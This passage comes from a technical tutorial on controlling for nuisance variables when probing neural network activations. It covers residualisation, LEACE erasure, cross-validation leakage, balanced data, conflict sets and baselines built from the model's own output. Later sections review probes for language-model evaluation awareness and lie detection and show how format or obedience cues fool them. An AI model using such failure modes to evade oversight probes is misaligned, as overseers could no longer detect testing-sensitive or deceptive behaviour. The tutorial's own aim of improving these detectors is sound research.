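A correction in *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* shows how easily these scores get mixed up. The paper probes networks that predict properties of molecules. Its nuisance variable is composition (the share of each element and the number of atoms), and its main target is an energy gap that composition alone predicts with an R² of 0.392. For one network, MACE, an earlier version of the paper reported a score of 0.78 after controlling for composition, and the current version reports 0.36. The paper attributes the old score to residualising only the target and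 not the activations, which let the probe still use composition. But a linear probe gains nothing from composition once the target has no linear relation to it. The old score probably included the variance that composition alone predicts, since MACE has a partial R² of 0.644 on the remaining 0.608 of the variance, and 0.392 + 0.644 × 0.608 ≈ 0.78.

### Linear concept erasure

Residualisation requires the value of the nuisance variable for every example, including the test examples. Linear concept erasure requires it only for the examples used to fit the eraser, which is a fixed map that can then be applied to new activations.

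*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) introduced the standard tool and proved that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess at predicting a category if and only if the average activations are the same in every category. This result covers all the usual convex losses, so the earlier argument about logistic regression and reasoning types is a special case of it.

LEACE makes the averages equal in three steps:

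1. Subtract the overall mean and rescale the activations so that all directions have the same variance and are uncorrelated.
2. Find the directions in which the activations covary with the nuisance variable, and set the activations to zero along them.
3. Undo the rescaling and add the mean back.

For a nuisance variable with two groups, these steps reduce to one formula. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the groups' average activations, $\mu$ the overall mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix. Then

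$$h' = h - \delta\,\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}.$$

LEACE uses each example's activations to estimate a fraction, which measures how strongly the example resembles one group or the other. It then subtracts that fraction of the difference between the groups' average activations. Of all linear edits that equalise the averages, this one changes the activations least in mean square.

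Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Logistic regression then predicted gender no better than chance, while its accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. To erase parts of speech, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, removed 360, yet parts of speech could still be predicted more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

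If an edit may use each example's nuisance value, the smallest edit that removes the covariance replaces the activations with their ordinary regression residuals. The two methods often give similar results. In *Information Routing*, where composition consists of only six numbers, their scores for the energy gap differed by 0.012 on average.

### Linear removal leaves nonlinear traces

Both methods remove only linear relationships. Suppose $N$ is spread evenly around zero and one activation equals $N^2$. This activation has no linear correlation with $N$, so residualisation leaves it unchanged. A nonlinear probe can still recover the size of $N$ from it, but not the sign.

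Such traces probably explain why boosted trees in *Information Routing* could still predict average atomic mass, with an R² of 0.68 to 0.95, after composition was subtracted. Ridge regression scored about −0.003 on the same residuals, but this is not evidence that the removal worked. The subtraction guarantees a score near zero for any target that is linear in composition, and average atomic mass is a weighted sum of the element shares.

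The paper recommends using only linear probes on residualised activations, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. If the target depends nonlinearly on composition, the nonlinear traces of composition left in the activations can help a linear probe too, and the researcher will credit the score to molecular geometry. The paper acknowledges that its results count such traces as geometry. Replacing ridge regression with a small neural network raised the score for the energy gap from 0.100 to 0.439 on one version of MACE. The paper attributes the gain to geometric information that a linear probe can't reach, but the result for atomic mass suggests that some of it could come from composition.

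A further check compared isomers, which are molecules with the same atoms in different arrangements. A linear classifier used the difference between two isomers' residualised activations to predict which one had the larger energy gap, with an accuracy of 66.5 to 94.6 percent depending on the network. This is good evidence that the networks encode more than composition, but it doesn't show that the subtraction worked. Both isomers have the same composition, so the subtraction changes their activations by the same amount, which cancels in the difference. The original activations would have given the same result.

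*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) also found large nonlinear traces after LEACE. The study erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four vision networks' activations for celebrity photographs. On the data used to fit the eraser, a linear probe for the erased attribute had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as the theorem guarantees. On new photographs, linear probes reached 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90.

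Adding nonlinear terms to $N$ before subtracting reduces the problem. For example, the fMRI study subtracted the effects of age squared and age multiplied by sex, as well as age and sex. A researcher can then test whether a nonlinear probe can predict the nuisance variable from the residuals on new data.

### Fitting the removal outside the folds

With cross-validation, the regression that removes the nuisance variable should be fitted on the training part of each fold and then applied to the test part. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted people's gender from brain scans while controlling for brain size, since men's intracranial volume is about 15 percent larger on average. Residualising the whole data set before splitting it into folds made the predictions worse than they should have been, and in some tests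 accuracy was significantly below chance. The bias disappeared when they fitted the regression on only the training part of each fold.

Below-chance accuracy seems odd, since a classifier that has learned nothing should score at chance. The extreme case, in which the target is a linear function of the nuisance variable, shows how it happens. Residualising the whole data set makes the covariance between the target and each residualised activation $\tilde h$ exactly zero, so that

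$$\sum_{\text{train}} \tilde h_i\,(t_i - \bar t) = -\sum_{\text{test}} \tilde h_i\,(t_i - \bar t).$$

If an activation happens to rise with the target in the training examples, it must fall with the target in the test examples. The probe learns the training pattern and applies it to the test examples, where the relationship is reversed. When the target and the nuisance variable are only correlated, the training and test sums don't have to cancel exactly, but the subtraction still makes them more likely to have opposite signs.

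The size of this bias depends on the network and the data. In *Information Routing*, moving the subtraction inside the folds raised the energy-gap score from 0.444 to 0.513 for one network and from 0.090 to 0.101 for another. Every other step that uses the data also belongs inside the folds. *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, a recent brain-decoding study, uses only training examples even to scale the nuisance variables.

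### Removing the target along with the nuisance variable

Removing the nuisance variable can also remove what the researcher wants to measure. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, showed this for iterative nullspace projection, which repeatedly trains a probe for the nuisance variable and deletes the direction that the probe uses. They proved that the probe can use features of the target even when the nuisance variable's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. If the target's features happen to separate those examples, giving these features some weight moves the boundary further away. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the target's features too. In experiments on four data sets, the damage grew with the correlation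 between the two variables, until a classifier for the target did no better than chance.

LEACE works in one step, so it avoids much of this damage, but it still removes directions that the two variables share. In the last row of the table above, the network's only activation equals the target and is correlated with the nuisance variable. LEACE therefore deletes it, and the probe's score falls from 1 to 0. Residualising both the activation and the target on the nuisance variable would have given a partial R² of 1.

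He and colleagues explain the conflict by splitting the covariance between activations and nuisance variable into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(H,N) = E\big[\mathrm{Cov}(H,N\mid T)\big] + \mathrm{Cov}\big(E[H\mid T],\,E[N\mid T]\big)$$

The covariance between the activations and the nuisance variable has two parts. The first is how they vary together among examples with the same target value. The second exists only because the target is related to both. LEACE makes the total zero. Suppose a two-valued target is correlated with the nuisance variable, and the erased activations still differ on average between its classes. Then the second part isn't zero, so the first must cancel it. Erased activations that keep linear information about the target must therefore also keep linear information about the nuisance variable within at least one target class.

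They measured the effect on 19,237 chest X-rays. The target was a collapsed lung, and the nuisance variable was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat one. About 88 percent of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11 percent of those without. These are AUROC scores for probes on RAD-DINO, a network trained on chest X-rays:

| Probe for a collapsed lung | Original activations | After LEACE | After erasing within diagnoses |
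|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

Much of the signal that the linear probe lost after LEACE came from the overlap between tube and diagnosis, and the neural network could still use most of it. A researcher who saw only the linear scores would therefore overestimate how much the original probe had relied on the tube. The erasure also reversed the linear probe's dependence on tubes. When the comparison images showed neither condition, collapsed lungs with a tube were easier to detect than those without one before LEACE (0.949 against 0.886) and much harder afterwards (0.614 against 0.808). Klein likewise found that erasing a nuisance variable reduced, but did not eliminate, probes' sensitivity to edits of that variable in the input text.

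The last column shows a variant of LEACE, proposed by He and colleagues, that removes only the directions that vary with the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. This makes more sense for probing than erasing the total covariance, because it removes the nuisance variable from a network that encodes only that variable but keeps the target in a network that encodes only the target. The method uses the target's labels, so researchers must fit it on training examples alone. It also needs enough examples of every combination of target and nuisance variable, and only about 100 of the images used to fit it had a tube without a collapsed lung.

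Residualisation with each image's own label had a worse side effect, which was in effect to add the tube label to the activations. The average difference between images with and without a tube is largely a difference between collapsed and healthy lungs. Subtracting it from the activations of every image with a tube moves those images away from images without a tube that have the same diagnosis. Within diagnoses, a small neural network then detected tubes better than it did from the original activations, by 0.07 to 0.14 AUROC.

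### The study of reasoning types

The study of reasoning types by Sahoo and colleagues is the extreme case. The features they subtracted included the benchmark, which matches the label exactly, so the design guaranteed that the probe would fall to chance.

Sahoo and colleagues' own control confirms this. They also trained a probe to identify the benchmark, and its accuracy fell too, from 100 percent to about 33.5 percent, after the subtraction. That drop doesn't show that the network can't tell a science exam from a logic test. They note that subtracting the benchmark's identity may remove genuine signal. A milder test would subtract only the number of answer options and the response length, but they leave it to later work.

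Their other checks on format are inconclusive. The probe was still nearly perfect when restricted to the two benchmarks with four options per question, so option count can't fully explain its accuracy. They also report that a classifier given only the option count was right 33.3 percent of the time. It should have been right about two thirds of the time, because only the abductive questions have two options, so this check probably contains an error.

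They also found support in the model's behaviour by comparing each written answer with descriptions of the three kinds of reasoning. The closest description matched the intended kind 42.5 percent of the time, which they call marginally above the 33.3 percent expected by chance. With several hundred answers, the nine-point gap is far larger than sampling error would explain, but the answers' vocabulary could explain it.

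Finally, they tried steering. They took the difference between the average activations for two kinds of reasoning and added it at layer 32 while the model retried questions it had got wrong. This corrected 40.0 percent of the answers, compared with an average of 31.7 percent for 20 random directions of the same size. Five of the random directions did at least as well, which gives

$$p = \frac{5+1}{20+1} = 0.286.$$

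Random directions are a good control, because any push of that size may change some answers. But the test used at most 15 questions, so the gap between 40.0 and 31.7 percent is little more than one question. Even if the real direction had beaten all 20 random ones, $p$ would have been 0.048. The experiment could have detected only a very large effect, so the result is weak evidence that the direction plays no part in reasoning.

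### When to remove and when to add

Some brain-imaging researchers object to adding confounds as features in a decoding model. *Confounds in neuroimaging* argues that this would be counterproductive, because confounds contain information that the researcher doesn't want the prediction to use. That is a good reason not to report only the joint score. It doesn't apply to the difference between the joint score and the score from the confounds alone, because that difference already excludes what the confounds contribute by themselves.

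To measure how much the activations predict beyond a nuisance variable whose value is known for every example, it is usually better to add the variable to the probe's inputs than to subtract it from both the activations and the target. Subtraction can at best give the same answer. Adding the variable also lets the researcher use a nonlinear probe and a nonlinear baseline, which predicts the target from the nuisance variable alone, without relying on a linear subtraction.

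Removal is useful when the test examples lack nuisance labels, or when the researcher wants to pass the edited activations back through the network to see how its output changes. It is safest when the nuisance variable is only weakly related to the target. LEACE lowered the AUROC of linear probes by less than 0.02 on average for the face attributes, most of which were weakly related to the nuisance variable, compared with 0.176 on the X-rays.

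Before removing the nuisance variable, the researcher should check how well it alone predicts the target. If it predicts the target perfectly, neither subtracting nor adding it can separate the two, and the researcher needs different data.

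## Collecting data in which target and nuisance come apart

If a target and a nuisance variable agree in 990 of 1,000 examples, only the other ten can show which of the two a network encodes. Joint regression, residualisation and erasure all depend on those ten to separate the two variables.

A standard formula gives the cost of near-agreement. Suppose a researcher codes both variables as −1 and 1, and regresses an activation on both to estimate how much it changes with the target while the nuisance variable stays fixed. With $n$ examples, noise variance $s^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$ between the two variables, the variance of the estimate is about

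$$\frac{s^2}{n(1-\rho^2)}.$$

If a binary target and nuisance agree in 99 percent of 1,000 examples, and both values are equally common, their correlation ρ is 0.98 and $1-\rho^2$ is about 0.04. For separating the two variables, these examples are about as informative as 40 in which the variables are uncorrelated. Writing 40 such examples may well take less work than adjusting for the correlation.

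Sometimes choosing better examples from existing data is enough. Chile and Argentina cover nearly the same range of latitudes, so among their cities, country is a poor predictor of latitude.

### Balanced training data

In a balanced data set, every combination of target and nuisance value is equally common. Kumar and colleagues tested the effect of balancing when a network lacks the target. They trained text classifiers that didn't use a certain concept, then fitted probes for it. On balanced data the probes were right about 50 percent of the time, no better than chance. Their accuracy rose as the concept became more correlated with the classifiers' task, even though the networks still lacked the concept.

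Balancing also matters when the network encodes both variables. Let one activation equal the target $T$ plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$, and let another equal the nuisance variable $N$ plus independent noise of the same variance. The best linear probe for $T$ then has the weights

$$w_T = \frac{1+\sigma^2-\rho^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}, \qquad w_N = \frac{\rho\,\sigma^2}{(1+\sigma^2)^2-\rho^2}.$$

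With 90 percent agreement (ρ = 0.8) and a noise variance of 1, the weights are 0.40 for $T$ and 0.24 for $N$. The probe uses $N$ because its reading of $T$ is noisy and $N$, being correlated with $T$, helps predict it. In balanced data, ρ and $w_N$ are both 0.

A penalty on large weights can add to the problem, as Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, show. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance of the activations along their $j$-th principal direction, and $v_j$ is the probe's weight after rescaling that direction to unit variance, the penalty is proportional to

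$$\sum_j \frac{v_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

The probe is therefore less likely to use a low-variance direction and tends to rely on a nuisance variable that dominates the activations. Whitening removes this bias by making all directions uncorrelated and equally variable before the fit, and it requires no nuisance labels. In a simulation, Holstege and colleagues gave the nuisance feature five times the scale of the target feature and made the two agree in 90 percent of 1,000 training examples. Whitening led to almost perfect accuracy on balanced test data, as long as there were fewer noise features than examples.

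However, both features in that simulation had a noise variance of only 0.01, for which the formulas above give weights of 0.97 and 0.02. With a noise variance of 1, even a whitened probe would have weights of 0.40 and 0.24. Whitening can remove the reliance caused by the penalty, but not the reliance caused by correlated training data.

### Conflict sets and second conditions

A conflict set consists of test cases in which the usual correlation is reversed. Take the earlier network that encodes only $N$, whose probe scores 0.90 when $N$ has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. If the correlation is $\rho$ in the training data and $\rho'$ in the new data, the score becomes

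$$R^2 = 2\rho\rho' - \rho^2.$$

The score falls to 0.05 if the new correlation is 0.5, to −0.90 if it is zero, and to −2.71 if it is −0.95. A probe on a network that encodes the target with a little noise scores about 0.91 in all these cases.

The formula also shows when transfer to a second condition is uninformative. If $\rho'$ is close to $\rho$, the score drops little whichever variable the probe uses. A researcher who reports that a probe transfers to another data set should therefore also report the correlation between the nuisance variable and the target in that data set.

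Klein reports a failed conflict test on online comments. The target was toxicity, the nuisance variable was whether a comment mentioned Muslims or LGBTQ people, and the two agreed in 90 percent of the training data. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.93 to 0.94 on data similar to the training data. Every probe that had scored near the best there scored below 0.5 on the conflict set, so they tended to rank harmless comments about these groups above toxic comments that mentioned neither.

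A failure may also occur because the test inputs look unfamiliar. *Do-JEPA* (2026) avoids this problem in a simulated task where an agent pushes a block. In training, a pattern in the image border has a correlation of 0.95 with the contact and action geometry that reverses at test time. The pattern never affects the physics, and the image encoder was pretrained on both versions of it. A nuisance variable can also dominate activations without preventing good predictions. In this task, the pattern moved the activations 3.16 times as far as one step of physics did, yet linear probes located the block to within 4.88 pixels, compared with 113 for a trivial baseline.

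Failing a conflict test shows that the probe relied on the nuisance variable, but the network may also encode the target. Refitting the probe on balanced data can reveal whether it does. A probe can also pass the test without using the target. In a conflict set with two-valued variables, $N$ is always the opposite of $T$, so a score equal to $-N$ ranks the examples perfectly. Klein therefore treats the conflict score as a stress test, not a measure of validity.

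### Editing only the nuisance variable

Psychologists say that a measure of one trait has discriminant validity if it doesn't depend on a related trait once the first is held fixed. Measures of the two traits may still be correlated, because the traits themselves may be correlated in the population. Ordinary probe scores can't test whether a probe has discriminant validity, since the restaurant-review probe described earlier would have a perfect AUROC if it computed $T + \alpha N$ with any α between 0 and 1.

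Klein tested discriminant validity by editing texts to change only the nuisance variable. The study covers four main pairs of target and nuisance in two open language models, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. For each pair and model, Klein fitted 70 standard probes, ten variants at each of seven layers. The variants were a difference of class means, logistic regression with five penalties, and partial least squares (which first compresses the activations into a few components) with four settings. Klein trained each probe on 2,000 texts.

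Klein measured a probe's sensitivity by dividing the average change in its score after a nuisance edit by the average gap in score between the two target classes. A sensitivity of 0 means the edits have no net effect, and 1 means they shift the score as much as changing the target class would. The table covers probes trained on texts in which target and nuisance agreed 90 percent of the time. It gives the range of sensitivity among those statistically equivalent to the best probe, with an AUROC within 0.01 of it.

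| Target | Nuisance variable | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion of a restaurant's service | Opinion of its food | 0.54 to 0.83 | 0.25 to 0.63 |
| Surgeon or nurse | Gender | 0.09 to 0.42 | 0.11 to 0.33 |
| Negative product review | Negation | 0.03 to 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.11 |
| Negative product review | First person | 0.11 to 0.22 | 0.06 to 0.25 |

For Qwen, changing only what a review said about the food therefore shifted the "service" score by more than half of the gap between good and bad service. The AUROC would not have revealed this. Choosing the probe with the highest AUROC does not reliably prevent it either, since the rank correlation between AUROC and sensitivity ranged from −0.61 to 0.38 across the settings. Checking that a probe responds to the target also doesn't rule out sensitivity to the nuisance variable. In the restaurant reviews, every probe with nearly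 the best AUROC responded roughly in full to edits of the service opinion, but their sensitivity to the food ranged from −0.10 to 0.89.

Any edit might shift a score slightly, so Klein also made placebo edits, which replaced neutral words with synonyms. These typically shifted scores by only 0.01 to 0.06. But on the restaurant reviews, the placebo edits were smaller than the real ones, which makes them a weaker control there.

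In the product reviews, negation is naturally related to sentiment, appearing in 64 percent of negative reviews and 30 percent of positive ones. First-person wording is not, since it appears in 66 percent of negative reviews and 68 percent of positive ones. Yet when Klein made each of these nuisance variables agree with the target in 90 percent of the training texts, the probes came to depend on first-person wording at least as much as on negation. A researcher who accidentally creates a correlation while assembling a data set can therefore end up with a probe that relies on something irrelevant to the target in ordinary text.

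### What balancing fixed

With balanced training data, the net effect of nuisance edits mostly disappeared. Among probes with nearly the best AUROC, sensitivity stayed within 0.08 of zero for gender, negation and first person, and ranged from 0.02 to 0.28 for the food opinion on Qwen. The typical absolute shift for an individual review was still 0.25, which is larger than the average suggests because shifts in opposite directions partly cancelled.

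Klein attributes the remaining dependence on the nuisance variable to the angle between the target and nuisance directions. Suppose that changing the target moves the activations by a unit vector $u$, and changing the nuisance variable moves them by a unit vector $v$. In balanced data, the difference between the class means points along $u$. A probe that uses this direction changes its score by $u \cdot u = 1$ when the target changes and by $u \cdot v$, the cosine of the angle between the two directions, when the nuisance variable changes. For service and food, that cosine was 0.65 to 0.83, so a difference-of-means probe for service still depends heavily on food even when the data are perfectly balanced.

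Logistic regression can do better by finding a direction that responds to $u$ but hardly to $v$, if the noise isn't too large. On balanced restaurant data, the selected logistic probe had a sensitivity of 0.13 on Qwen and about zero on Gemma. This is a good reason to prefer logistic regression to a difference of means for measuring a variable.

### Choosing among probes

If balanced training data aren't available, researchers can still choose a probe with a conflict set. This requires nuisance labels on some development data but no edited texts. Klein compared the probe that had the highest ordinary AUROC on development data with the one that had the highest AUROC on development conflict cases:

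| Nuisance variable | Chosen by AUROC | Chosen by conflict set |
|---|---|---|
| Food, Qwen | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Food, Gemma | 0.41 | 0.26 |
| Gender, Qwen | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Gender, Gemma | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| First person, Qwen | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| First person, Gemma | 0.10 | 0.08 |

The average loss in AUROC was at most 0.012. Some loss was expected because the test data had the same 90 percent agreement as the training data, so relying on the nuisance variable still helped at test time. For negation, the usual choice was already insensitive, and selection changed little.

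This is an improvement, but a sensitivity of 0.54 is still far too high for a measure of service. Including probes with the nuisance directions erased among the candidates lowered the sensitivity to 0.34, and to 0.02 or 0.03 for gender. Collecting balanced data is the better remedy when the researcher can do it.

### When an edit changes something else

An edit isolates a nuisance variable only if it changes nothing else. Crowd workers had written the restaurant edits, and a language model wrote the others. Klein kept an edit only if two other checks by language models found that the target was unchanged. 93 percent of the gender edits passed, but only 41 percent of the restaurant edits did, leaving 86 of the 210 restaurant pairs. Using all 210 gave higher sensitivities but ranked the probes similarly.

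To test the filter, Klein planted errors in accepted edits. Both judges accepted at most 10 percent of the edits with reversed opinions, changed occupations or garbled text, but 52 to 88 percent of those with a minor fact changed. Two other language models rated 12 to 22 percent of a sample of accepted negation edits as wrong. Most of these edits had added a negation, for example by turning "one-of-a-kind" into the weaker "not ordinary". Removing a negation can make the sentiment stronger, since "bad" is harsher than "not good". A good sentiment probe should respond to these changes in strength.

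Rewriting a text twice can cancel some side effects of the rewriting. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) developed this method in *RATE* for reward models, which score a language model's responses. In one test, they added typos only to film reviews that began with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. When GPT-4o rewrote that version to begin with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero.

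The same subtraction should work for probe scores if its assumptions hold. Reber and colleagues assume that the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the score independently of the edited attribute. Fixing typos fits the first assumption well, but the negation edits violate it, because adding a negation tends to weaken an opinion and removing one tends to sharpen it. Double rewriting would not remove that difference.

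Mechanical edits avoid some of these problems. In video, a researcher can change the colours without changing the motion. *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) measures how far changes in hue, brightness and colour move a network's activations, and compares this with the effect of matched physical changes. But even simple edits may produce inputs unlike anything in the network's training data, and a probe's response to those may be a poor guide to its behaviour on natural inputs.

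### Probes for evaluation awareness

Several groups have used probes to study evaluation awareness, meaning whether a language model registers that someone is testing it. A common approach is to train a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages. Benchmarks often have a rigid format, such as a question with four lettered options, so the probe could succeed by recognising the format.

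Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, separated format from purpose by collecting both evaluation and deployment prompts in benchmark and casual formats. The benchmark-format evaluation prompts came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, three standard question sets. The casual deployment prompts were users' opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations. Devbunova matched these two groups in length, with 1,076 prompts in each. A language model rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as benchmark questions to produce the deployment prompts in benchmark format. The casual evaluation prompts were the first lines of dialogues from MuTual, a test of dialogue reasoning.

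The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and casual ShareGPT messages. The paired probe was trained on all four groups, so format no longer predicted the label. Both were logistic regressions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the share of prompts each probe classified as evaluation at layer 24.

| Prompts | Purpose | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
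| MuTual lines | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| ShareGPT messages | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ShareGPT messages in benchmark format | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting the ShareGPT messages in a formal, academic tone without changing their structure had almost no effect, so formality doesn't explain the result. Some of the rewrites initially included an answer, and before they were cleaned, the standard probe classified only 55 to 70 percent of the multiple-choice versions as evaluation. Without the cleaning, the study would have underestimated the effect of format.

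Devbunova concludes that the paired probe learned the context of the prompt. That is possible, but every deployment prompt came from ShareGPT and every evaluation prompt came from somewhere else, so a probe that recognised ShareGPT's topics would give the same results. The MuTual lines were also shorter than the other prompts, and an opening line of dialogue hardly looks like a test. The test prompts were a random fifth of the same data, so they can't show which of these the probe learned. A better test would hold out a source of deployment prompts and a source of evaluation prompts.

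In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on a standard set of 400 evaluation and deployment prompts. Its AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher on rewritten versions of held-out prompts. But Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, reports that word counts alone separate the original 400 prompts with an AUROC of 0.993. The rewrites may well have kept enough of the same cues to explain the probe's score.

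Noël also shows how much a probe's results depend on the prompts used to build it. Noël combined six ways of announcing an evaluation with six ways of announcing ordinary use, and put identical task texts inside all 36 combinations. Each combination gave a direction in the activations, which Noël scored on the same 400 prompts. Across four Qwen2.5 models, the correlation between this score and the logarithm of model size ranged from −0.99 to 0.94, depending on the wording. Averaging over more tasks barely helped, but averaging over about nine wordings would be enough under fairly generous assumptions.

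Changing the training contrast only partly solves the problem. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built their probe from 16 pairs of prompts that mentioned either a real user or an AI evaluator. They tested it on chat messages and questions from an honesty benchmark. AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer of each of the six models, and it was below 0.5 at several layers. The probe couldn't have learned benchmark format from its training pairs, but the test prompts differed in source and format, so a direction that responded to either could have separated them.

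### Lie detectors and unnamed nuisance variables

Language models are usually trained to be honest and to follow instructions, so true answers are often also obedient ones. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) built a conflict set to separate the two. One prompt asks for the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, and the probe has to rank "(13)", which is correct but disobeys the instruction, above "[11]", which is wrong but obeys it. They tested eight published probes and an adapted version of one of them on Llama 3.3 70B. Eight of the nine had an AUROC between 0.03 and 0.39, so they mostly ranked the obedient answer higher.

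The ninth probe scored 0.956, but probably because of the $-N$ problem. It scored 0.000 on a conflict set about the beliefs of a character the model was playing, and 0.196 on a test that the other probes mostly passed. Its scores apparently run in the wrong direction in general, which happens to give the right ranking when obedience and truth conflict.

von Klinski and colleagues then trained a probe on simple facts, and included questions for which the prompt told the model to answer incorrectly. Both possible answers appeared in the training data, labelled by whether they were true. This probe scored 1.000 on the obedience conflict set. As they point out, that isn't surprising, because they designed the training data to break this correlation. More convincingly, it scored 0.976 when they put true and false answers after the same instruction to play someone who denies established facts,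 such as a flat-earther. The best earlier probe scored 0.901.

Passing the available conflict sets doesn't rule out other nuisance variables. On Gemma 4 31B, a probe that uses the follow-up question "Did you lie?" after each answer was almost perfect on all three of von Klinski and colleagues' conflict sets, which covered obedience, the likelihood of the answer and the character's beliefs. But it scored 0.171 on the test with fact-denying characters. Something other than those three variables must have caused the failure, and the researchers expect that there are many more such variables.

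A probe's false positives are a sensible place to look for nuisance variables. *Probing the Probes* (2025) trains a second, deliberately misaligned probe on 50 examples that lack the target concept but have features correlated with it, then compares it with the original probe. If the two probes are similar, the original probably relies on those features too. The researcher still has to work out what the examples have in common before testing it with a balanced data set or an edit.

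## Comparing the probe with the model's own output

Every study of a trained network has at least one nuisance variable, the network's own output. The output usually correlates with many properties of the input, and the activations have to contain the information that determines the output. A probe can therefore predict those properties just by detecting the upcoming output.

### Why the last layer needs this control most

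A language model needs only one more linear step to turn its final activations into an output. Let $h$ be the activations at the last layer, after normalisation. Each token has a weight vector $u$, and its logit, the score that the model later converts into a probability, is $u \cdot h$. For a yes-or-no question, the model's answer depends on the margin between two logits:

$$m = (u_{\text{yes}} - u_{\text{no}}) \cdot h$$

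This margin is itself a linear probe. If its correlation with the target is 0.9, a probe fitted to the last layer with enough data will reach an R² of at least 0.81, even if the model computes nothing else about the target.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports a probe at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B that predicted whether the model would refuse a question or answer it wrongly. The probe was 7.4 percentage points more accurate than the best classifier that used only the prompt. But when the probe's weights were passed through the model's output layer, the ten highest-scoring tokens were all forms of the word "as". Nearly all of the model's refusals begin "As of my knowledge cutoff", so the probe was detecting the first word of the refusal, which a control for the prompt doesn't rule out.

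A researcher can control for the output by predicting the target from the output alone, then from the output and the activations together, and comparing the two scores on held-out data. This is incremental R² with the output as the nuisance variable. For a language model, the output is a set of token probabilities; for a video model, it is the predicted frame; and for a model of an environment, it is the predicted next state.

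### How much of the output to include

A language model's output could mean its top answer, the logits of all the candidate answers, or the logits of every token in the vocabulary. The choice can change the result completely. Let $Z$ be the correct answer, $R$ the final activations, $S$ the candidates' logits and $\hat Z$ the top-scoring candidate. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, point out that

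$$H(Z \mid \hat Z) \ge H(Z \mid S) \ge H(Z \mid R),$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about $Z$. A probe can therefore beat the model's top answer even if the activations contain nothing that the logits lack.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, measured how much this matters. They asked Qwen3 models whether a candidate conclusion follows from the premises of an argument. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. They tested the probes on argument structures absent from the probes' training data.

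| Measure | 0.6B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answer | 0.500 | 0.932 | 0.848 |
| AUROC of the yes-no margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUROC of a linear probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |
| Accuracy of the margin with a fitted threshold | 0.810 | 0.927 | 0.942 |

The smallest model answered YES every time because its margin for YES over NO was positive on every trial. But the margin was usually larger for valid conclusions than for invalid ones, so comparing the probe with the answers alone would overstate how much information the output lacks. Replacing the zero threshold with a single value fitted on other arguments raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. The probe's AUROC was higher than the margin's by 0.076 for the smallest model and by only 0.008 for the largest.

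The 8B model's written answers had a different problem, as 113 of them contained neither YES nor NO. Using written answers as the baseline would therefore suggest that the 8B model expresses less of what it computes than the 4B model does, when the models differ mainly in how well they follow the answer format.

These gaps are differences between separate predictors, so they may understate what the activations add to the margin. But the margin is only one number, and a classifier fitted to more of the logits might close them.

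Adding more logits makes the baseline stronger. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) asked vision-language models whether an image contained a certain object. The logits for "Yes" and "No" mainly contained information that affects the answer, such as how noisy the image was. Probes given more of the top logits could also recover the object's size and material when the question hadn't mentioned them, and some information about other objects in the image.

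If the baseline includes every logit, the last layer's activations generally add no information. Qwen3-1.7B computes about 152,000 logits from 2,048 activations by a linear map, so it is normally possible to solve for the activations from the logits. Researchers should therefore choose which logits to include based on their claim. If they claim that a model "knows" an answer it doesn't give, they should include at least the logits of all the candidate answers.

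When a model writes a longer answer, the baseline should include its text too. Villuri and colleagues also had models write their own conclusions, and tried to predict which were correct. For the 4B model, ten simple text features, such as length and format, reached an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for a probe. The models often failed by writing fragments, so many errors were obvious from the text.

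### Interpreting a gain or its absence

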